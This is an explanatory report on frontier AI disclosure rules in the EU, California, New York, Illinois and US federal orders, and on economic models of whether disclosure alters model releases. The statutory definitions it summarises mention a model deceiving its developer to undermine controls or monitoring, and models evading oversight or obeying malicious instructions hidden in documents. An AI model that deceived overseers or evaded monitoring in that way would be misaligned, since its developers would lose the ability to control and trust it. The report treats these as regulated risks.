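# Mandatory Disclosure of Frontier AI Plans: Does It Change Which Models Are Released?

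## What AI developers must disclose, to whom and when

Frontier AI disclosure rules require companies that build the most capable AI models to give information about those models to the public or to a government. In the European Union, the AI Act's disclosure duties began in August 2025. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois begin to apply on 1 January 2027. The United States federal government ran a compulsory scheme for about fifteen months, dropped it in January 2025, and has since turned to a voluntary one. Lawmakers hope that companies will choose more carefully what they build and release if they have to show their plans and test results. How far the rules can have this effect depends on what information they cover, who receives it, and at what point in a model's life.

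### Four decisions and four kinds of duty

A developer makes four important decisions about a large model. It first decides whether to start the main training run, which can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Later it decides whether to use the model internally for research, programming or testing. It also decides whether to release the model as a service, where customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive a copy. Finally, it decides whether to release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a file that anyone can download and run.

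The company can reverse most of these decisions. It can halt a training run, withdraw a model from its own staff or shut down a service, though a customer may have already done damage. But nobody can recall published weights once strangers have copied them. Theft of the weights can be just as irreversible, so the rules treat their protection separately.

The information at issue covers training plans (how much computing power a company means to use, and for what sort of model), deployment plans (who will get access, after which tests and with which safeguards) and the security of the model's weights. Developers can publish it, usually on their websites, or give it to an authority in confidence. Publication lets researchers, journalists, customers and rivals look for gaps, but a precise account of how a company guards its weights would also help someone trying to steal them, so companies tend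 to keep that part vague in public. The timing of disclosure matters at least as much as the audience. If the information arrives before training, every later decision is still open. A report due at release arrives after the company has decided to release the model, and a report after an incident can only affect what happens next.

Legal duties also differ in what happens after disclosure. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and the developer still wants to release it. Under a disclosure duty, the developer must report the finding, but no official can forbid the release. A publish-and-follow duty requires the developer to publish its own safety rules and keep to them, so the release is illegal if those rules exclude it at that level of danger, but probably legal if they are vague. Under prior notice with power to stop, the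 developer files its plan and waits for a set period, during which an authority may object, set conditions or go to court. If the authority does nothing, the release can go ahead. Many countries use a procedure like this for large company mergers. Under a licence, as with a new medicine, the developer may not release the model until an official has agreed.

### The federal scheme of 2023 to 2025

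American disclosure rules began with developers' plans. According to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client note from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Biden White House secured voluntary promises from leading developers in 2023 to test their systems before public release. On 30 October 2023 President Biden went further with Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information. The section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from every company developing, or showing an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a broadly capable model that could pose a serious risk to security.

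Companies had to report any training they were carrying out or planning, and how they protected it physically and digitally. They had to state who owned and who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and the measures they had taken in response. Until federal standards for these tests existed, companies were to report whatever they had already learned about whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The interim threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and total power, which gave the government a second way to notice a big training run.

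The Commerce Department tried to make this routine. After a pilot survey, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The bureau would then send questions on the matters in section 4.2, and the company would have 30 days to answer. Developers would thus have disclosed their plans well before they had a model to release. The rule would have created only a duty to disclose to an authority, without giving the bureau power to delay or forbid anything.

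The department never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists it as defunct. Because the quarterly reports never began and companies would have answered in confidence, the episode provides almost no evidence on whether advance reporting changes a company's plans. It does show that a government could write a duty to report planned training in a few paragraphs, with a threshold that a company could apply to itself in advance.

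### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will.

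That last alternative makes the notice due earlier. A training run of this size requires long planning and reserved chips, so the provider will usually know the total compute before it starts. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission told providers to estimate that figure before the main training run. The notice can therefore reach the Commission before training begins, or early in it. The provider must show that the model meets the criterion and may argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk, but it need not explain what it intends to do with the model.

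Developers disclose more under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework, a document on how they will assess and limit catastrophic risk. It includes estimates of when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built, which are the closest thing in the current rules to a forecast of its plans.

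For each new model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. It describes the model, the assessment of its risks, the safeguards and security measures, and the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due by the time they place the model on the European market, though in some circumstances they may send an interim version by then and the full report up to fifteen business days later. Signatories publish only summaries, and only to the extent that these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.

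The Commission has had enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. European officials can stop a release, which no American authority can do under the rules described here. But the Act has no waiting period, so a company may deliver its Model Report and open its service on the same day, and any restriction would come after customers had begun to use the model. The European scheme falls between a duty to disclose and a system in which regulators receive prior notice and can block a release.

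### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) shares most of its wording with the other two state laws. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, traces all three to one regulatory template.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any "frontier developer", defined as a person who has trained or begun to train a general model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury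 of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use, such as a model evading the company's oversight. The subject that directly concerns release is how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively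 inside the firm.

Legislators left the substance of the disclosures to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis for members of the legislature, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and follow it, so how much the law constrains a company depends on how specific the company makes its framework. After a material change to the framework, the company has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and nothing in the statute delays a release in the meantime. On a plain reading, a developer could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and publish the justification some weeks later.

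A developer must publish a transparency report on its website for each new or substantially modified model, "before, or concurrently with" deployment. A smaller frontier developer need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers already tend to publish a system card, which reports on a model's tests and safeguards, and this satisfies the duty if it contains the required information.

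A developer must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company can therefore use its strongest model internally for as long as it likes without publishing a report. However, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

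Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The statute bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It does not provide for routine checks by anyone outside the company that the disclosures are true and complete.

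Employees provide a partial substitute. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with directors and officers every quarter. If a developer was not following its framework, officials would most likely learn this from an employee.

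Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the civil penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A new firm with little revenue and a very capable model therefore has duties under SB 53 but faces no fine under that clause for ignoring them.

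SB 53 was much narrower from the start than SB 1047, an earlier bill that was vetoed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's sponsors then responded to opposition by dropping independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models in internal use. Most of the law's requirements have applied since the start of 2026. The state is due to begin publishing yearly anonymised summaries of incidents and employees' reports by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

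### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York arrived at nearly the same text after amending its original bill. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the amending bill to 6 January 2026. The original required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and give them to the authorities, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The June version also prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That clause would have gone beyond disclosure, because a court could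 have held a release itself unlawful.

New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such prohibition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's thresholds, framework and transparency report, with some changes of wording that may matter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A developer needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than quarterly. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and may write further rules, including reporting requirements. The act has no whistleblower protection.

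New York also added a rule that no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company by its names, addresses, major owners and contact persons. Training runs, safety tests and release dates are not among the listed contents. A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, but the requirement differs from a licence because the act gives the office no stated ground for rejecting a complete filing. The office prescribes the form of the statement and can require more information in it, so a future official might try to turn it into something closer to a filing of plans, though the present text does not oblige anyone to do so.

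Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most provisions apply from 1 January 2027. They include a disclosure statement like New York's, but Illinois requires companies to renew it every year, while New York requires renewal every two years. The framework requirement applies from 1 January 2028. That delay will make little difference to large developers, since California already requires the same document.

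The main new requirement in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act and to anything else the audit reasonably requires, but it can limit review to the developer's premises and forbid copying. The audit report describes material deviations and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

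Neither California nor New York requires this kind of verification. Under the statute, the auditor examines whether a company has met the section's requirements, which largely means whether it followed its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether a given model was safe to release. An annual audit also usually comes months after the releases it covers, so if a company skipped a promised test in February, the auditor might not report it until the following winter.

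### The four critical safety incidents

All three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, the event that a frontier developer has to report to the authorities. Any one of four things qualifies:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them away, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
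3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model deceives its developer in order to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Deception by a model is the only incident a developer must report before anyone has been harmed, and only if the developer concludes that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The theft of a complete set of weights is not reportable by itself. During the final negotiations, California's sponsors deliberately narrowed several categories to events with actual harm. The law's whistleblower chapter kept a wider version, which covers thefts of weights that lead to property damage. It is still disputed whether the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,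 met the definition.

European signatories of the Code of Practice must report a different list of incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. They must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a death within ten.

American deadlines for reporting incidents vary by state. California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and this period can begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline by prolonging an internal inquiry. All three states require a report to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are not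 public, but anonymised totals will be published once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If the federal government adopts an equivalent rule, each state can accept reports made under that rule instead of its own.

### The federal order of June 2026

The US federal government has so far kept to voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency may designate a model that passes a certain level as a "covered frontier model". Agencies were also to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company can ask whether a model in development qualifies,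 give the government access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The government gets access for up to 30 days before the company's planned release to those other partners, which comes before any general release. It could in principle test a model well before the first paying customer uses it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an earlier draft, rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pressed for 14.

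Under this scheme officials receive the model itself, so they can run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's description. This allows better verification than any state law does. However, the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so if an agency found something alarming, it could warn the company and try to persuade it, but the company could still release the model. The benchmarking also covers only cyber capabilities, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model qualify.

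Companies may still have reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues expect that those that stay out could be at a disadvantage when the government awards contracts and selects trusted partners, and they advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. They compare the order with the work of Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models before release on a voluntary basis but has a more established role.

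Outsiders know little about how the scheme works. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), which made it harder to inspect than the AI companies' own system cards.

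At the end of September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House document called "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised independent audits, internal controls that monitor what their models can do, and a board-level committee to review reports on those controls. Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*); "morally binding" is the president's phrase. The commitment adds a promise of verification at the federal level, but the companies have no legal duty to keep it.

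### Which rules reach a plan in advance

The table sets the rules side by side. New York's law and most of Illinois's have yet to take effect.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Timing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023, revoked 2025) | Training, or intent to train, above 10^26 operations | Planned training; ownership and protection of weights; red-team results | Commerce Department | Ongoing; quarterly under the 2024 proposal | Under the Defense Production Act |
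| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10^25 operations | Notice that the model qualifies; framework and Model Report under the Code | Commission; some summaries to the public | Notice within two weeks; Model Report by market release | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500m revenue | Framework; transparency report; internal-use summaries; incidents | Public; summaries and incidents to the state in confidence | Report by release; summaries quarterly; incidents in 15 days | Up to $1m per violation |
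| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As California | As California, plus a statement of identity and ownership | As California | As California; incidents in 72 hours | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As California | As New York, plus a yearly audit | As California | As New York | Up to $1m, then $3m |
| US Order 14409 (June 2026) | Advanced cyber capability in a classified test | Access to the model | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None; voluntary |

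The European notice is the only compulsory filing now in force that can arrive before training starts, and it reveals little beyond the model's existence and size. The revoked American order would have produced much more information. Under California law, a company's duties as a frontier developer begin when it starts a large enough training run, but it does not have to tell anyone that the run has started.

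A published framework is a plan of a kind. It describes in general terms what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, and it exists before any particular model does, but it does not reveal which models are coming or when. For models used internally, the state laws require companies to give officials periodic summaries of assessments they have already made. Staff may have been using a model for weeks by the time officials read the summary.

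Disclosure rules cover the release stage most fully, but they also give the least notice there. California, New York, Illinois and the European Code all let developers wait until the day of deployment to report. Only the voluntary American scheme gives officials access to the finished model for a period before release.

The state laws make no separate provision for releasing weights. Their definition of "deploy" covers making a model available for use, modification or copying, so it includes both downloadable weights and paid services. A company releasing the weights of a frontier model must publish the same report, at the same stage, as one launching a service that it could later shut down.

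## Theory: how a duty to disclose could change a release decision

Most reports these laws require arrive on the day of release or later, after the company has decided. They can still influence the decision, because managers know months ahead that they will have to publish and can guess how people will react. A company that expects a bad reaction may delay the model, strengthen its safeguards or limit who gets access. Whether it does so depends on who would react to the report and how much their reaction would harm the company.

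### Routes from a report to a decision

The most familiar way disclosure could change a release decision is through customers and investors. If a system card shows that a model often obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents, a bank can buy from a competitor, and shareholders who expect lost sales can sell their shares. This works only if readers understand the report, have an alternative, and stand to lose from the danger themselves. With catastrophic risk, the buyer's own stake is small. A software company that rents a model is hardly more exposed than anyone else to an epidemic that another customer starts with the model's help, so it has little reason to pay extra for a safer model. Investors care only as far as they expect a disaster to cost the company money, which depends mostly on courts and regulators.

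A published rule gives staff and journalists a fixed text to compare with what a company does, so they can hold it to its word. An engineer who knows that a promised test never took place can complain, resign or go to the attorney general. For this to work, the promise has to be precise enough for a breach to be identifiable, and people with inside knowledge have to be able to speak safely. Outsiders also need common standards for judging a company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) expects public disclosure to work through governments, media, civil society and academic researchers acting together, with clear standards. It makes this point when discussing "transparency washing", a term for openness that makes nobody accountable.

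Disclosure gives courts evidence. If a company has published a test result showing a danger and released the model anyway, an injured person has less to prove. European law goes further for products in general, since courts may order a defendant to hand over technical documents and presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. A company can also be sued over what it says about its risks. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a court allowed investors in BioVie, a life sciences company, to pursue a securities fraud claim because its risk disclosures were arguably misleading. But a lawsuit needs an identifiable victim, a provable link between the model and the harm, and a defendant with enough money to pay, and all three could be missing after a catastrophe.

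A regulator can also use a report to decide when to act. According to Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the authority receiving the report must keep the information secure, understand it, have the legal authority and resources to respond, and act impartially. Of the authorities that now receive reports by law, only the European Commission can order a model withdrawn. In the American states, a worrying report can lead to a warning or a new bill.

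Finally, preparing the disclosure could itself change the decision, even if nobody outside the company reads it. To write a safety framework, someone has to decide which test result would make the company stop, and to write a Model Report, someone has to collect the results and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. In the process, managers may notice a problem that nobody had raised with them before. This works only if the people writing these documents can influence those who make the release decision. If a compliance team drafts the document after the company has fixed the launch date, writing it is unlikely to change anything.

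### Why silence can count as bad news

A well-known result in economics, called unravelling, suggests that companies might reveal their risks even if no law requires it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the argument step by step.

Suppose five developers have tested their models, and each knows its own safety grade, from A for the safest to E for the most dangerous. Customers prefer safer models but can't see the grades unless developers publish them, and nobody can fake a grade. If all five stay silent, customers treat each model as average, a C. The developer with the A then gains by publishing. Customers now know that the silent models run from B to E, so their estimate of a silent model falls below C, and the developers with the B and the C also gain by publishing. Only the D and the E are then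 unpublished, and the developer with the D publishes so that customers don't mistake its model for a worse one. Customers can then infer that the one remaining silent developer has the E.

The argument needs several assumptions, most of which are doubtful for frontier AI. One is that everybody knows the developer has tested. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that when customers don't know whether a company has tested, one with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one that never tested. Outsiders rarely know which dangerous capabilities a developer has tested for, especially in a model that it uses only internally.

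The grades must also be truthful. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the result depends on anti-fraud law strong enough to keep sellers truthful. California's ban on false statements helps, but AI developers mostly design and mark their own tests, so one company's honest "low risk" may rest on a much easier test than another's.

Customers can also conclude little from a developer's silence if publishing has drawbacks. A detailed account of a model's tests may help competitors or attackers, so a developer could have good reason to withhold it even if the model did well on them.

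The audience must also all want the same thing, and the company must know what that is. CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that silence can be the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. Evidence that a model can break into a corporate network unaided will alarm a regulator, but it may attract a security firm that wants to buy the model, and investors may take it as proof of technical leadership. Because these audiences disagree about what counts as good news, the chain of reasoning doesn't start.

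Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion when a company discloses nothing. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* finds that companies have less incentive to disclose voluntarily if even a small fraction of buyers always assume that a product is very safe.

Unravelling may help to explain why leading developers published system cards before any law required them. A legal duty can add to this by fixing a list of contents, so that readers know which items to expect and can learn something from a blank or evasive entry. Readers must still care about the answer and be able to act on it.

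### A release worth $400 million

An example can show how large the reactions would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that releasing a model now instead of later is worth $400 million to a developer. Releasing it now carries a 5 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and waiting until better safeguards are ready removes that chance. The developer would bear a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

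The expected harm is 5 per cent of $10 billion, or $500 million. The developer gains $400 million by releasing now and expects to pay $50 million of the harm, so releasing leaves it $350 million better off than waiting. If its $400 million gain is also society's gain, society is $100 million worse off. The loss to society is larger if some of the developer's gain would come from competitors, and smaller or zero if customers would gain a good deal beyond what they pay.

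Even if regulators detected every violation and always imposed the full fine, California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would lower the developer's advantage only from $350 million to $349 million, and New York's $3 million for a repeated violation would lower it to $347 million. On the same assumption, a European fine of 3 per cent of turnover would exceed $350 million for a company with annual turnover above about $11.7 billion. But a developer that publishes an accurate report and then releases the model may not have broken any disclosure rule, so it may not face a fine at all.

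Disclosure would therefore stop this release only if the reactions of customers, investors, staff, courts and officials together cost the developer more than $350 million in expectation. A 35 per cent chance of losing contracts worth $1 billion in profit would just reach that figure. Courts alone could stop the release if they made the developer bear more than 80 per cent of the harm instead of 10, but only a company with over $8 billion could pay such a judgment. Several smaller reactions could also add up to enough. If publication made lawsuits easier to win and so raised the developer's share of the harm from 10 to 30 per cent, this would cost it another $100 million in expectation, and the other reactions would have to cost it only $250 million.

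Only costs that the developer can avoid by waiting count towards the $350 million. If customers who read about the dangerous test result would leave whether or not the developer released the model, waiting does not prevent that loss, and the developer would have done better not to run the test.

Developers usually have more than two options. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that can give defenders early access to an AI system with strong cyber skills. In the paper's model, releasing the system to everyone at once doesn't help defenders, because it speeds up both sides and attackers need fewer steps to exploit a flaw than defenders need to patch it. Early access gives defenders a temporary lead. The laboratory sets the length of that period by weighing the benefit to defenders against the losses from delay. Under the paper's estimates of real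 AI capabilities, some period of early access was best for both the laboratory and the defenders. That laboratory counts the defenders' welfare in its own payoff, while the developer in the present example bears only a tenth of the harm.

Suppose a staged release would earn $300 million instead of $400 million and cut the chance of disaster from 5 to 2 per cent.

| Choice | Gain to developer over waiting | Expected harm | Developer's share of harm | Net result for developer | Net result for society |
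|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to all now | $400m | $500m | $50m | +$350m | −$100m |
| Staged release | $300m | $200m | $20m | +$280m | +$100m |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The developer still prefers releasing to everyone over a staged release, but only by $70 million. A reaction to disclosure that costs the developer $70 million is much easier to imagine than one that costs it $350 million. On these figures, disclosure is far more likely to change how a company releases a model than to make it withhold the model, and the staged release is also the best result for society.

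### Less testing

A company could have skipped the tests it reports. Polinsky and Shavell study this problem with a model in which companies don't know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out, and the cost varies by company. Buyers can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has tested its product.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, 300 companies are each equally likely to have a safe or a dangerous product. A product is worth $100 million if buyers know it is safe, nothing if they know it is dangerous, and $50 million if nobody knows. A hundred companies can test for less than $30 million. If disclosure is voluntary, those hundred test. Fifty get good results and publish them. The other fifty say nothing. Buyers cannot tell them from the 200 that never tested, so they value every silent company's product at the average, $40 million. Testing is then worth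 $30 million to a company, because it has an even chance of raising its product's value from $40 million to $100 million and loses nothing if the result is bad.

Now a law makes companies publish whatever they find. A company that publishes nothing can no longer be hiding a bad result, so its untested product is worth $50 million. A tested product is worth either $100 million or nothing, an average of $50 million. Since testing gains a company nothing on average, no company will pay for it. Buyers lose the fifty good results they used to see, and the law reveals no bad ones.

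In the full model, companies adjust their prices to what they learn, so testing keeps some of its value under a duty to disclose, though always less than without one. Polinsky and Shavell don't conclude that such duties are a mistake, because buyers still get everything that companies do find out, and either system can be better for society.

Kolt and colleagues note that requiring AI developers to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some of them from testing rigorously. The effect is probably weaker for tests that developers need anyway, such as those that show how well a model writes software, because companies want to advertise the scores. Developers are most likely to skip tests that are expensive and have no commercial use, such as a long trial of whether beginners can carry out dangerous laboratory work with a model's help.

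The law could require the tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how much companies find out, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A fixed list of AI tests would leave similar gaps and become outdated faster. It could still set a minimum, and officials or independent assessors who test a model themselves can look for dangers that the list omits.

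Another response is to protect companies that report. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, rules that shield a company from liability for what it discloses, because without them developers may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. But a broad safe harbour would weaken the effect of disclosure through the courts. If it removed the developer's liability for a tenth of the harm in the release example, releasing now would be worth $400 million to the developer instead of $350 million. A narrower rule could bar the use of the report itself as evidence but leave the company liable for the harm.

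Liability can also give a company its own reason to learn how risky its product is. Under strict liability, a company must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it was careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then lead to the same result. They assume, however, that the victims are customers and that the company can afford to compensate them. A developer that couldn't pay a $10 billion claim has much less reason to find out how likely such a claim is.

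### Faster races

Disclosure may also show competitors how close they are to the leader. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works; otherwise, the system causes a disaster. A number called enmity measures how much the teams mind losing. At 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

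Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary over a range twice as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution. By the model's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Disaster is more likely when capabilities are public because the leader reduces its precautions whenever the second team is close behind. When capabilities are private, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and weak teams seldom win. Openness is safer in some other cases. With an enmity of one half and a capability range half as wide as the most a team can gain by dropping every precaution, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when capabilities are private and 67 per cent when they are public.

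In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and found that public information is usually safer than private information, and more dangerous only when a small lead makes victory nearly certain. They give historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built quickly in response. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close competitor, and it pushed the United States to speed up its delayed satellite programme.

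Two recent models give openness a more useful role, because their companies can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that would each stop developing a dangerous technology if the other stopped too. If news of a stop travels slowly, neither gains by stopping first, and both may race on until disaster is certain. If the news is fast and accurate, both companies stop in every equilibrium (a set of strategies from which neither company wants to depart). But when the companies trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can do harm by tempting each to wait until the other has stopped.

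*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. Mutual restraint is harder to sustain if each company can hide its internal models until deployment, because a company that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. But when the risk to the companies' own profits is low, they race at full speed even if each can see everything the other does.

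The models disagree largely because they describe different kinds of race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once and a single winner takes the prize, so news that a rival is close can only make a team more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies make decisions continually, so each can reward the other's restraint. Frontier developers release new models every few months and observe a good deal about one another, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's description better, at least until some company believes that its next model will decide the race.

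The effect also depends on what companies must disclose. A transparency report published on release day gives competitors little extra information, since they can try the model themselves. A public notice of planned training, or of a powerful internal model, would reveal much more. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a company that can prove it has found a dangerous capability. A public warning helps defenders prepare, but a rival also infers that the company is probably ahead and may speed up its own research. As an example of a company responding to this kind of news, Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

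The companies with the most to lose from a faster rival therefore keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 per cent of advanced companies that find a danger publish it, against 28 per cent of other companies, and the rival speeds up after 61 per cent of warnings. If companies can also report confidentially to defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of warnings, and accident risk falls by more than six times as much.

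Under the same assumptions, a law that forced every company to publish such findings would raise accident risk by 0.2 percentage points compared with no warnings at all, because warnings would no longer come disproportionately from companies that are behind, and the rival would speed up every time. A duty to report every finding confidentially would lower the risk by 0.4 points. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that whether a disclosure duty helps or harms can depend on who receives the findings.

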